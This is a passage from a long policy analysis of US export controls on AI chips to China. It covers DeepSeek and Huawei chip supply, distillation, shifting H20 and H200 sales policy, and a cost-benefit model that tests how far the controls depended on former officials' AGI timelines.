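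DeepSeek has also been moving towards Chinese chips. In April 2026 Huawei announced that DeepSeek's latest model could run on its Ascend chips, though according to The Wire China some reports suggested that DeepSeek had trained it on restricted Nvidia chips. Estevez thought the Huawei chips were more useful for inference than for training. DeepSeek's researchers had found that the Ascend 910C performed 60% as well as an H100. Epoch AI writes in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that the software for Chinese chips is unstable and badly documented, so it expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training wherever they can get them.

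DeepSeek now plans to buy far more chips from Huawei. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a one-gigawatt site, too large for Huawei to supply from stock. If the site uses roughly as many chips per unit of power as Horinger, it would need about half a million, or a third of what Huawei expects to make in 2026. An order that large would make DeepSeek much less dependent on Nvidia, but it would take chips that other Chinese companies also want.

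### Learning from a rival's model

Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, has helped Chinese companies keep up with fewer chips. An American company that wants its model to solve advanced physics problems can pay physicists to write problems with worked solutions, which is slow and expensive. Or it can use reinforcement learning, but if the model succeeds only once in 50 attempts, the company has to generate 50 long answers to get one worth learning from.

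Once this training has worked, the model solves such problems nearly every time. A Chinese developer can open an account like any other customer, submit many problems and collect the solutions. It then trains its own model to predict those solutions token by token. The developer doesn't have to pay physicists or generate failed attempts, and the American company's chips do most of the calculating.

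Distillation complicates the theory behind the controls. The officials wanted American companies to use more compute to extend their lead, but each improvement in an American model also makes its outputs more useful for training rival models. McGuire acknowledged to the Council on Foreign Relations that the benefit from distillation was growing as the models improved. He still expected the gap to widen, because distillation replaces only some stages of training, and a company that has copied a model's skill still needs its own chips to run the model for its customers.

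Parekh writes that Anthropic and OpenAI began policing distillation much more aggressively in September 2026. Chinese researchers believe that the newest American models leave a statistical fingerprint in their text and give worse answers to suspicious accounts. In the October discussions at DeepSeek, researchers estimated that the American lead could grow to nine months if distillation became impossible.

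If that estimate is right, distillation has reduced the lead the United States would otherwise have by between a third and two-thirds. Companies could then double the current lead by guarding their own models, without any new chip rules. But the estimate is a guess that reached the public third-hand, and determined developers may well find ways around the new safeguards, for instance by using accounts in other people's names.

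### A policy that kept changing

Washington has not kept one policy in place long enough to see its effects. In 2025 the Trump administration banned sales of Nvidia's H20 to China, reversed the ban, and then announced on December 8 that it would also let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. That day, American prosecutors were indicting people for smuggling the same type of chip. Estevez told The Wire China that the H200 was "multiples better" than the limit his agency had set and that he would not have allowed the sales.

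McGuire calculated that importing three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own chipmakers could produce in a year until 2028 or 2029, but far fewer arrived. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, Washington began reviewing applications case by case in January and approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. It also charged a 25% tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States. This time Beijing held up the shipments, because it wanted Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, while some 600,000 were in Hong Kong, not yet cleared to enter mainland China.

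An H200 does arithmetic at about the same speed as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong were equivalent to two-thirds of Huawei's output for the year, or more than seven data centres like Horinger. China's own restrictions, rather than the American controls, kept them out of mainland China. McGuire wrote in December 2025 that China's earlier refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a tactic to get better chips. China was then offered better chips but restricted those too, which suggests that Beijing was more serious about self-sufficiency than he thought.

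Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. On November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said, without giving a reason, that the company had stopped shipping them. She was standing in for Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the H200 sales and had just lost his job over allegations about his private life. Nvidia's board reinstated him on November 23 after consulting senior American officials. Tatlow (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back for Nvidia*, thinks the terms of his return may tie Nvidia more closely to the American government as democratic and authoritarian countries slowly build separate AI technology. Analysts cited in ChinaTechNews' *How Jensen Huang’s Nvidia return could deepen US rift* (2026) expect conflict between a White House that wants steady relations with Beijing and an incoming Democratic Congress that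 wants tighter controls.

As these sales stopped, the administration restricted chip rentals. Its rule of November 19, 2026 gives data centres that already provide a lot of computing power to Chinese companies 90 days to get a licence, as Morrison Foerster explains. Parekh reports that Moonshot had relied on foreign data centres for the vast majority of its Nvidia chips and had used them to train Kimi K3. Moonshot has since dropped a planned $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia.

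All this makes it hard to tell whether the controls have worked. For most of the time since 2022, Chinese companies could legally buy some useful Nvidia chip, and until November 2026 they could legally rent the best ones. Supporters of the controls can attribute every good Chinese model to these gaps, and critics can reply that the US government seems unable to produce a policy with fewer of them. BIS has around 175 enforcement officers, two of them in mainland China and one in Hong Kong.

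The evidence is clearer for the restrictions on chipmaking equipment and access to TSMC than for the ban on selling finished AI chips. Those restrictions have lasted longest and are largely why Huawei's output is small. Some chips have got past the sales ban, which has also changed with the politics and lately overlapped with a Chinese ban on buying them. Chinese companies would certainly have had more compute without any controls, but no one can say how many months of the American lead are due to the controls.

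### Did the controls push China to make its own chips?

Critics have warned since before 2022 that the controls would create the competitor they were meant to hold back. By August 2025, a Huawei executive was claiming that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. The production figures don't support this, but Huawei's sales are growing quickly, and its customers now include companies that used to prefer Nvidia.

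Estevez rejects the charge. He told The Wire China that China was already set on self-sufficiency and that nothing the Biden administration did would have changed that. He also disputed that keeping China on American chips would have been worth much, because he considers a Chinese model running on American chips to still be Chinese technology.

He is probably right about the Chinese government, which had been trying to build a chip industry for decades. His answer is less convincing about Chinese companies. In 2022 Nvidia had almost the whole Chinese market for AI chips because customers liked its chips and software. A government can subsidise a chip factory, but it is much harder to make successful companies buy worse chips and spend years fixing the software. The American ban gave Chinese companies a reason to do so, and their large orders now help pay for Huawei's next chip. Beijing's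 own limits on imports would have had some of the same effect, but Beijing might not have dared to impose them if the United States had still let Chinese companies buy whatever they liked.

The controls have probably made China's AI chip industry larger than it would have been, but they have also kept it from getting the chipmaking machines and memory it needs to catch up. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) think Huawei is unlikely to catch Nvidia by 2030. If they are right, the harm to the US will come later, when China has a complete supply chain of its own and Washington has nothing left to withhold that China needs. Huawei is already working on a way to stack layers of transistors, which would make up for some of the machines it can't buy, and plans to use it in AI chips from 2030.

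For now, the controls cost American companies less than the sales they lose in China. McGuire notes that Nvidia used to earn 20% to 25% of its revenue there. But he told the Council on Foreign Relations that every American AI company was short of chips, so Nvidia can sell other customers most of the chips it doesn't sell to China. The cost would rise if demand for AI chips fell.

China has since used similar controls of its own. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, a group of metals that electronics and arms manufacturers need, and its rules also covered goods made in other countries. Estevez thinks Beijing was responding to Trump's tariffs. He argues that it would have acted in 2022 if the chip controls had been the reason, but he accepts that Beijing learned to exploit supply chokepoints by watching the United States.

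### The deal nobody offered China

Mallaby's main objection is that the controls may have prevented the United States and China from controlling the spread of AI together, as the nuclear powers did with the bomb. He argued that in 2022 the administration had to choose between worrying mostly about China having powerful AI and worrying mostly about terrorists, rogue states and everyone else having it, because a country that is being denied chips won't help keep AI away from others. In his view, treating China as a partner might have made cooperation possible.

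Mallaby is most worried about models that anyone can download. When Anthropic and OpenAI found that hackers were using their models for a large cyberattack in Mexico, they could cut off the hackers' access. Nobody can cut off access to a downloaded model, and users can remove its safeguards. An American ban on publishing such models would be useless if Chinese companies kept releasing theirs. But Mallaby thinks that if both governments agreed, they could impose limits on almost everyone else, because other countries would need American or Chinese technology to build anything comparable. Those countries would get access to AI in return for accepting the limits, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 offered civilian nuclear power to countries that gave up nuclear weapons.

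McGuire said the officials had considered cooperation and rejected it. He thought managing AI jointly with China would be "profoundly more risky" than having a large American lead, which the officials believed they could get. They also didn't expect China to keep an agreement. McGuire said Chinese leaders see arms control as something the United States used to make the Soviet Union lose the Cold War, and he pointed out that China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992.

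He also thought that countries could cooperate while competing. During the Cold War, the United States developed locks that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code, and it quietly cooperated with the Soviets on them because neither side wanted a stolen bomb to go off. China could have an interest in a similar agreement on AI that helps people make biological weapons, whether or not it gets American chips. He also argued that since the best downloadable models come from China, slowing Chinese AI also slows the spread that Mallaby fears.

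Mallaby's alternative seems implausible for 2022. Few people outside the AI companies expected models to become so powerful, so it is unclear what the two governments would have negotiated about or why Beijing would have given anything up. His case is stronger for the years since. On a recent trip to China, he found company leaders and academics debating how to keep AI models under human control, which is evidence against the idea that the country has no interest in the subject. But those people don't decide Chinese security policy, so their views are weak evidence of whether the government would keep a treaty.

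McGuire expects better algorithms to give dangerous abilities to small models that run on an ordinary computer. Chip controls can delay this but not prevent it, and he admitted that he had no good answer. If the controls offer only delay, the United States will eventually need some agreement with China, the other country that can build such models. The controls might make China more willing to negotiate, because it is behind, or less willing, because it no longer trusts the United States. Neither man had evidence about which effect the controls would have.

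### A lead that someone has to use

Buchanan defends the controls on narrower grounds than McGuire does. He told ChinaTalk that the best case for the American lead in computing power is that it "buys us time", and that a country gets "zero points" if it wastes that time. He divides the competition with China into making the best models, spreading them around the world, and using them for national security, and compute mainly helps with the first.

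Buchanan fears that American companies will invent the most powerful AI but that another country's armed forces will be the first to reorganise around it. His example is the tank, which Britain and France had by the end of the First World War but never worked out how best to use. Germany did, and overran much of Europe with it at the start of the Second. He would like the government to find someone like Hyman Rickover, the admiral who brought nuclear power into the American navy, to do the same with AI.

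Slow adoption could erase a lead measured in months. Suppose an American agency needs a year to approve a new model for secret work, and a Chinese company produces an equally good one six months after the American model comes out. If the Chinese armed forces can put theirs to use within six months, both countries will have the same ability on the same day, and the chips will have made no difference. McGuire agreed that speed of adoption matters with the current lead, though he thought faster adoption could not overcome a lead of 18 to 24 months, which the United States doesn't have.

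Buchanan was not optimistic in late 2025. The White House had helped agencies hire probably more than a thousand people for AI work in 2023 and 2024, but he thought the intelligence agencies had since lost some of the people who understood the technology best. The new administration had fired one of them, the National Security Agency's chief AI officer.

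## What did these officials believe about when powerful AI would arrive?

A six-month lead in AI matters much more if AI is about to transform warfare than if that change is twenty years away. Yet Sullivan gave no date for powerful AI in two major speeches on technology before the chip controls. The most definite forecasts from his former team come from 2025, after the people who made them had left government. By then ChatGPT and the first reasoning models had changed what many people expected of AI, so these forecasts are poor evidence of what the same people thought in 2021.

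### Before ChatGPT

Sullivan made no prediction about AGI in his speech to the NSCAI in July 2021, the same summer the Principals Committee approved the new technology strategy. The text published by the White House is mostly about technology and democracy. He described an early wave of optimism about the internet, a second wave in which authoritarian governments learned to use it for control, and a third that democracies could still bring about. He mentioned AI in connection with Chinese cameras that recognise faces and gaits, genetic data, foreign students with doctorates in the field, and the Pentagon's ethical principles. He said the AI behind the surveillance systems was "advancing rapidly", and he spoke of competition over "the years and decades ahead".

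He also hinted at work he wasn't ready to discuss, saying that "quieter initiatives" with allies on export controls would pick up pace in the coming months. His staff had an initial plan for the chip controls by the end of that year. If he was keeping the details of that plan out of his speeches, he could have been keeping out his expectations about AI too.

His speech of September 2022, three weeks before the controls, gave a clearer timeframe. In the White House text, he expected computing, biotechnology and clean energy to be especially important "over the coming decade", and suggested that 80% of the country's success would depend on a fifth of its technologies. He was judging whole fields, and what he said applied to clean hydrogen as much as to AI. He didn't say how long the United States would need its lead in chips, or what future development it would need the lead for.

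The best sign that anyone in the White House was thinking about AGI this early is a 2022 planning exercise described in The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*, published at the start of 2026. According to the article, Sullivan assembled the exercise in the Situation Room, where officials from several agencies considered how an AI arms race with China might go and how the government would respond. The possibilities included trade wars, real wars and "possibly even the arrival of AGI".

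If this is right, Sullivan took AGI seriously enough to have senior people spend time on it, which few governments were doing in 2022. But planners deliberately include unlikely events so that the government isn't caught unprepared. The list doesn't show that Sullivan was predicting AGI, any more than it shows he was predicting a war with China, which was also on it. The timing also matters, but the date of 2022 alone doesn't show whether the exercise took place before or after ChatGPT came out on November 30.

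### From ChatGPT to the end of the administration

While he was the White House's special adviser on AI, Buchanan recorded a podcast with the Washington AI Network (2024) in June 2024 and discussed the government's priorities that December at an event transcribed in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024). Both conversations took place more than 18 months after ChatGPT came out, so they are evidence of his thinking in 2024 but not of what he believed when he entered government.

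Sullivan's October 2024 speech is the most useful statement from anyone in office because he addressed timing directly. He did not side with either the experts who expected a transformation "well within this decade" or those who expected a plateau. He said the government had to be ready for wherever AI might be "in 2025, 2027, 2030, and beyond".

Neither of the earlier speeches had included years for AI progress. But he offered these years for planning, and gave no probability for any of them. His uncertainty seems to have been real, since he was asking an audience of officers to adopt AI quickly and a confident forecast would have helped his case.

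The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2024) on that day's National Security Memorandum made a weaker claim, but stated it more definitely. It said the memorandum's "fundamental premise" was that advances at the frontier of AI would have significant implications for national security "in the near future". Someone who expected AI to stop improving in 2025 could have agreed, because the models of 2024 were already useful for finding software flaws and analysing intelligence.

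Sullivan telephoned Axios with three days left in the job. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) summarises him as saying that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe and whether America or China prevailed, with progress now coming in months rather than years. This is much more urgent than the October speech, but the wording about timing is the journalists' own. In the direct quotes, Sullivan warned about lethal weapons in many hands, lost jobs and misinformation, and said that he was personally "not an AI doomer". He gave no date, and even the paraphrase leaves it unclear whether he expected AGI within a few years or thought that decisions made in those years would have lasting effects.

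Axios also reports that Biden's senior officials repeatedly brought up China in private conversations, and the need to keep it from winning the AI race. They could have had this concern without believing the race would end soon.

### After they left office

In March 2025, less than two months after the administration ended, Ezra Klein of The New York Times interviewed Buchanan for a podcast episode titled "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". The journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote in Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* that Buchanan thought transformative AI was likely to arrive before the end of the decade. Buchanan had also been trying to persuade journalists and policymakers to take this possibility more seriously. His forecast was much firmer than Sullivan's but weaker than the episode's title, because he thought it likely rather than certain and was no longer in the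 government. The AI researcher Marcus complained in *Ezra Klein’s new take on AGI* that Klein had treated AGI as imminent with too much certainty, so some of the confidence readers associate with the interview came from Klein.

Sullivan gave his fullest answer in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, recorded about a week after the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. When Nathan Labenz asked how soon he expected powerful AI, Sullivan called its arrival in the next couple of years a "distinct possibility" and said governments had to make policy on that basis. He didn't think it was inevitable, or certain to come by 2027, 2028 or even 2030. As in October 2024, his reason was that very smart people disagreed.

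Because the two answers match, Sullivan's later account of his own thinking is fairly reliable for the end of his time in office, but it is harder to extend to the beginning. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he had taken the possibility "very seriously" as national security adviser, a job he held for four years, but he didn't say when this started. He remembered that demonstrations of AI models made an impression on him early on. But Labenz describes AI as a relatively small part of Sullivan's work for most of those years, and Sullivan said he had used AI tools much less in office than he did afterwards.

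In the interview, Labenz also brought up *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, and the possibility that a leading developer might set off an intelligence explosion within two or three years. This would mean AI systems improving AI so quickly that progress escapes human control or understanding. Sullivan had read the scenario, sent it to many people and phoned some of them to ask how accurate it was. Some technologists called it totally credible and others less so. He accepted that it could happen in 2027.

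But Sullivan admitted that he struggled with abstractions such as AI improving itself until a data centre contains "a nation of geniuses". He preferred to think about cyberattacks, biological weapons and lost jobs, and considered the existential questions too "imponderable" for now. Labenz suggested that this approach depended on an assumption about timelines. Sullivan disagreed, arguing that working out how to handle the nearer problems would also better prepare the government for an extreme scenario, so his approach did not require him to dismiss short timelines.

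Chhabra was more definite. By September 2025 he was head of national security policy at Anthropic, and in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* he said "we still think you'll see transformative capabilities over the next three years", with "we" meaning Anthropic. He advised listeners to discount this somewhat, but said the consequences for strategy would be significant even if the chance was only a little over 50%, or 60% or 70%. He used these figures in an argument about preparation, and they are not quite his own forecast.

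His interviewer, Jordan Schneider, then asked how much a "single-digit, low double-digit probability" of such a strange future had influenced policy. Chhabra instead talked about what current models could do. He said Anthropic's engineers were using its coding model for about 90% of their tasks, and that a company demonstration suggested someone could repeat the theft of data from the credit agency Equifax for less than fifty cents' worth of computing. He neither accepted nor corrected Schneider's probability estimate.

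Later in the ChinaTalk conversation, he said that language models had been "a big focus" when the chip controls came into force in 2022, although nuclear weapons design was easier for people to understand. He recalled that the difficulty was getting people to think "a year or two ahead" when a technology was improving exponentially. This supports the view that the group expected language models to get much better, but it doesn't show that they expected AGI. He also described the rivalry with China as a possible "multi-decade contest", which suggests he didn't think the next three years would settle everything.

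McGuire has said the most about 2021 and 2022. In his interview for the Council on Foreign Relations, he recalled expecting AI to improve so fast that a model that seemed only "okay" might soon be extremely good. He gave no year for this. He also thought a model short of AGI would be extraordinarily valuable to a country's military and intelligence agencies if it could think as well as a person "even at niche tasks."

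Mallaby told McGuire that, two or three years earlier, the head of a major AI laboratory had said to him that it wouldn't matter if the chip controls leaked or failed to last. The United States only had to slow China down for three or four years, the laboratory head had argued, because by then the race would be over. Someone with very short timelines can reason this way, because on that view only the period before the intelligence explosion matters. McGuire replied that his colleagues had never tied the policy to such an event, though he acknowledged that some people did think that way.

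By 2026 McGuire thought that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He based this view on models that didn't exist when he helped write the controls, and he didn't present it as something he had foreseen.

Sullivan has continued to avoid naming a date. In February 2026, a PBS interviewer described an essay Sullivan had written with Tal Feldman for Foreign Affairs as setting out eight scenarios, which is consistent with his still being unsure. That October, he spoke at Harvard about the need for diplomacy with China and the danger that each side would neglect safety to beat the other. The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026) reports that he estimated the American lead at about six months, but it includes no estimate of when AGI would come.

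### Different forecasts of different things

These statements are about several different things, so together they are weaker evidence that Biden's team believed in short timelines than they might seem.

| Speaker and date | What might arrive | When | How sure he was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sullivan, October 2024 | AI whose abilities grow exponentially and build on themselves | Perhaps "well within this decade" | Reported it as the view of some experts and took no side |
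| Buchanan, March 2025 | Transformative AI | Before the end of the decade | Likely |
| Sullivan, summer 2025 | Transformative, powerful AI | In the next couple of years | A "distinct possibility", and not certain even by 2030 |
| Chhabra, September 2025 | Transformative capabilities | Within three years | Expected it, with some discount |
| McGuire in 2026, recalling 2021 and 2022 | Much more powerful AI | No date | Some colleagues were certain that the scaling laws would hold; others, perhaps including McGuire, thought it a strong possibility |

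Chhabra's word "transformative" is vague enough that his forecast could come true without AGI. His examples were coding and cyberattacks, and a model that changed both might still be unable to run a laboratory or plan a military campaign. Sullivan's phrase "distinct possibility" is just as vague. One listener might take it to mean 10% and another 40%, and Sullivan has given no number.

McGuire's row concerns the scaling laws, and confidence in them says surprisingly little about timelines. Suppose that an official in 2021 was 90% sure the laws would hold for the rest of the decade. He also thought that if they held, there was one chance in eight of AGI by 2030, and that if they failed there was none. His overall estimate would have been:

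0.9 × 0.125 ≈ 11%

If he had been completely certain about the scaling laws, the answer would have risen only to 12.5%. The answer depends almost entirely on the second number, which in turn depends on how much better models have to get to count as AGI and how fast developers can add compute. McGuire's description of colleagues who were "100% convinced" is about the first number, so an official could have been certain about scaling and still have had the low expectations of AGI that Schneider attributed to the group.

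### Memory, motive and secrecy

People who made a successful bet tend to remember being more confident in it than they were. ChinaTalk's introduction to its interview with Buchanan encourages this by describing a small team that acted "before the rest of the world grasped what was coming". The phrase refers to scaling laws and compute, but a reader in 2026 can easily take it to mean everything that has happened in AI since.

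On AGI, though, McGuire could have claimed to have seen an intelligence explosion coming, but he played down its importance instead. That makes him somewhat more believable. However, Mallaby had just argued that the idea of an intelligence explosion was too simple and that people in Silicon Valley had supported the controls because of it. A former official who wanted to defend the controls had good reason to say they never depended on that idea. Chhabra had the opposite incentive because of his position at Anthropic, which wants governments to prepare for powerful AI soon and to keep strict chip controls.

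All four of these witnesses supported the controls and worked together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their views separately or been on different sides. The lack of evidence about when Matheny expected AGI is especially unfortunate, because he was the most senior member of the group when it arrived. Buchanan's story about him concerns only how many other technologies offered the same leverage as chips. A former Treasury official who argued against the group in 2022 would be a valuable witness, because they would remember whether AGI came up in meetings and would have no reason to make the other side look far-sighted.

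The strategy paper of summer 2021 and any notes from the Situation Room exercise would be better evidence still, because they would show what officials wrote before they knew how things would turn out. Much of this material is probably classified, so the absence of AGI from the speeches of 2021 and 2022 is only weak evidence that officials ignored it. Even officials who expected AGI would have seen little benefit in telling Congress, the allies and Beijing that they were restricting a large industry partly because of a technology many people considered science fiction.

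The secrecy doesn't justify assuming that the group privately held in 2021 the views that Buchanan and Chhabra expressed in 2025. Between those years, ChatGPT showed that a language model could be useful to hundreds of millions of people, and reasoning models then improved quickly at mathematics and programming without a matching increase in the size of training runs. Either development could reasonably have shortened someone's timelines by years. Chhabra had also moved to a company where short timelines were the normal view. His and Buchanan's expectations in 2025 are well documented, but the only direct testimony about 2021 comes from McGuire, who remembers a steep curve but no specific date for powerful AI.

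## Did the view make officials give short timelines too much weight?

Buchanan and McGuire both say that the chip controls made sense whether or not AGI was close. Some critics doubt this. They suspect that the compute-centric view led officials to expect very powerful AI within a few years, and that officials therefore accepted drawbacks they would otherwise have refused. For the critics to be right, the view must have shortened the officials' timelines, the policies must have depended on those timelines, and the timelines must have been too short. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

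### What the critics say

The political scientist Henry Farrell made this charge in January 2025, as the administration was leaving office. In his newsletter, Programmable Mutter, he described the AI diffusion rule as a set of five bets: that AI would keep improving with compute and would need the best chips, that AGI was close, that export controls could keep those chips from China, that BIS could run such a large scheme, and that the next administration would keep it.

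The bet on AGI affected how much a small lead was worth. If strong AI soon helps to build stronger AI, a country that is ahead for a couple of years might stay ahead for good. If not, Farrell argued, AI will be less useful, and the lead will matter less and fade sooner. He thought such assumptions probably explained why an unnamed government official told the Financial Times that the United States was six to 18 months ahead of China and that "every minute counts". This remark is better evidence than most of what officials have said about timing, because the official made it before the administration ended. But an official who saw China catching up could have said the same without expecting AGI soon.

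Farrell also saw that short timelines can be used to excuse many practical problems. If a huge change really was about to happen, he wrote, the United States wouldn't have to get everything right, only stay ahead for long enough. The laboratory head who told Mallaby that a delay of three or four years would be enough, even with leaky controls, was relying on the same idea. An official who thinks the race will be over by 2028 can dismiss objections about lost markets and Chinese self-sufficiency because most of the harm would come later, but his country will still suffer that harm if he is wrong about the date.

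MacCarthy's February 2026 Brookings commentary extends this argument to the chip controls on China. He accepts that a blockade might have made sense if superintelligence was imminent and only American chips could produce it. He thinks this reasoning led to the 2023 update and the diffusion rule, and that without it strict controls mostly hand a huge market to Chinese chipmakers. He is more hesitant to attribute the original 2022 rule to this reasoning. His chronology supports that hesitation, since he says talk turned to superintelligence after ChatGPT came out, which was several weeks after the rule.

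A month before the 2023 update, O'Shaughnessy (2023) had already given a warning along these lines in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*.

Dean Ball, a lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan who left the government in August 2025, suspects a different motive. He told The Wire China that the military reason for the controls was "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves". In his view, the Chinese armed forces will do what they want with AI whether or not China can buy the H20, and the controls are really about ordinary consumer and business uses. If Ball is right, the official justification is misleading, and the real aim is economic competition unrelated to AGI.

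### Did belief in compute shorten their timelines?

The officials already believed that compute drives AI progress when they entered the White House in 2021, but nearly all their known statements about when powerful AI might arrive date from 2024 or later. If the belief had been enough to produce short timelines, there would probably be some earlier sign of them. Secrecy could explain the lack of earlier statements, but that possibility isn't evidence that the officials had short timelines.

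Kokotajlo, who was outside the government, wrote a scenario in 2021 that correctly predicted the rise of chatbots, $100 million training runs and sweeping export controls on AI chips, as he and Lifland recall in *AI 2027*. So someone thinking about rapid AI progress in 2021 could already foresee chip controls. The officials may have reasoned similarly, but no public record shows it.

The compute-centric view probably made these officials quicker to shorten their timelines after 2022, but there is little sign that it had given them short timelines before then. Someone who expected AI to improve steadily with more chips would have expected better models to follow ChatGPT, while others could have seen it as a clever product that might not lead anywhere.

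### Do the controls need AGI?

Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the chip controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies". He said the same of the CHIPS Act, the law that subsidises American chip factories, which he described as a supply chain policy. But he called the controls a good idea "given the importance of computing power", so his defence still depends on computing power being important, though not on when AGI arrives. He also disclosed that he does some advising for Anthropic, which wants strict controls.

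McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations that however far ahead the United States is, it would be worse off if China were closer. That is hard to dispute, but it doesn't settle how much the United States should give up for a lead. He said he would reconsider if slowing China down clearly hurt the United States, but that he disagreed with most arguments that it does.

A simple calculation shows when their defence works:

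net value = p × 10 + b − c

The policy is worthwhile when p is greater than (c − b) / 10. Here p is the chance that powerful AI arrives while the controls still make a real difference, and 10 is the value of being ahead if that happens. The term b is the ordinary military benefit, which the country gets even if powerful AI never arrives, and c is the total cost of the policy. All the numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of these quantities.

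| Ordinary benefit (b) | Cost (c) | Chance of powerful AI needed for the policy to be worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 | None |
| 0.5 | 1 | More than 5% |
| 0.5 | 3 | More than 25% |

Buchanan and McGuire claim that the controls belong in the first row, where the ordinary benefit justifies them by itself. If they are right, an official can think AGI impossible and still support the controls. To support controls in the second row, he has to take the possibility of powerful AI seriously, even if he thinks it unlikely. He needs something close to a forecast only for those in the third row.

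An official who put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 11% would support the policy in the second row and reject the one in the third. If he was 90% sure of the scaling laws when he made that estimate, becoming certain of them would not change either decision.

### The 2022 controls

Ball's objection bears mainly on b. A weapons laboratory can run its simulations on a modest number of chips, which smugglers can supply. If the Chinese armed forces need only that, banning sales to the whole country has little military benefit over a blacklist. The benefit is larger if they want AI throughout their logistics, command and cyber operations, because running models on that scale takes far more chips than smugglers can easily deliver. Estevez and McGuire had uses like these in mind. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*, still considers the loosening of chip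 controls the most worrying part of the Trump administration's retreat on technology policy towards China.

So b also depends on the compute-centric view. An official who thinks the number of chips matters little for military AI should set b low, even if he is very worried about China's armed forces.

Ball is at least partly right about economics. When McGuire listed the reasons for wanting a lead, he described military and cyber uses first and then mentioned the "tremendous economic benefits." But Ball joined the government in 2025 and was talking about the H20, so he did not see first-hand what officials wanted in 2022. Their first rule was also an odd way to hold back ordinary Chinese businesses, since it still let Nvidia sell them the A800 and H800.

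The controls cost fairly little at first. According to The Wire China, Nvidia's revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, although China's share of its total revenue fell from 21% to 13%. Nvidia did this by selling chips that stayed within the limits, which must also have reduced the benefit of the controls. The American government also risked its relations with Beijing. A passage from a WIRED article, reproduced by Ground News, describes the policy as "a high-stakes bet" that holding China back would be worth the lost exports and the "collateral damage to bilateral ties".

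If the military benefit and the cost were about equal, even a few percent chance of imminent AGI would have been enough to justify the controls. Many people who rejected imminent AGI in 2022 could have accepted a chance that small. McGuire's "no matter what" is too strong, because it assumes that the ordinary benefit exceeded every cost, including retaliation and any lost chance of a deal with China, but the case for the 2022 controls did not depend on short timelines.

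### The diffusion rule

The case for the diffusion rule depended more on timing. Controls on China already existed by January 2025, so the rule's benefit was whatever it added to them. It would have made it harder for Chinese buyers to get chips through other countries and required better security at foreign data centres. But limiting sales to India or Poland does not directly affect the Chinese armed forces.

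The rule also had a new kind of drawback, because it affected friendly governments. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the rule at the Defense Department, told The Wire China that the more American technology there is around the world, the more of it is likely to reach China, but that tighter limits may leave markets that Chinese companies could fill. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the rule as an attempt to balance control of the technology, promotion of American products, and bargaining leverage.

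If these costs put the rule in the third row, it was justified only if the chance of powerful AI arriving in time was above 25%. Buchanan would have readily accepted that it was, since two months later he thought transformative AI likely before the end of the decade. Somebody who put the chance at 10% should have opposed the rule, or at least the national limits. The White House's aim of keeping frontier training in the United States also makes most sense if something important depends on the next few generations of models. The rule was a good example for Farrell to criticize, because a disagreement about AGI could change the decision to adopt it.

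Estevez thinks critics exaggerate the rule's harm. He disliked some parts of it, but told The Wire China that a vetted company in a country that had an agreement with the United States could quickly have got more chips than it would need. He saw the rule mainly as a way to attach security conditions to sales, covering cyberattacks, physical access and remote use by Chinese customers. Officials who agreed with him could have supported the rule without expecting AGI soon, so it doesn't prove that the officials who wrote it had short timelines, though it would have been harder to defend without short timelines.

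### Controls that work slowly and wear off

The formula uses the chance that powerful AI arrives while the controls still work, which is narrower than the chance that it arrives soon. Estevez calls export controls "a time-based tool", and he told The Wire China that there is no point in keeping them once China can produce something as good. If China overcame the controls by 2035, they would do little for an official who expects AGI in 2045.

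The controls are also slow to take effect. CSIS argued in *Securing the AGI Laurel* that China could probably match the largest American training clusters for some time by concentrating its modified, smuggled and domestic chips in a few places. This would stop working once a single model needed millions of chips, which might happen by 2030 on current trends. McGuire made a similar prediction with his comparison to boiling a frog.

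If both are right, there is a limited period in which the controls matter most, and very short timelines can actually weaken the case for them. Suppose that in 2022 two officials expected the controls to make a serious difference only from 2026 to 2032. Their forecasts of when powerful AI would arrive might have been:

| Arrival of powerful AI | First official | Second official |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2026 | 50% | 5% |
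| 2026 to 2032 | 30% | 35% |
| Later or never | 20% | 60% |

The first official has much shorter timelines, but the second has slightly more reason to support the controls. If AGI had come in 2024, the 2022 rule would have done almost nothing to stop China from building it, because Chinese companies still had good Nvidia chips and the best models needed relatively few of them. The laboratory head's hope of delaying China by three or four years depended on the controls working almost at once, and the H800 shows that they didn't.

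Slow, gradually tightening controls suit someone who expects powerful AI in perhaps five to ten years, but are rather poorly suited to someone who expects it in two, unless that person also allows for it taking longer. This weakens the suspicion that short timelines must have been behind the policy.

### Were short timelines wrong?

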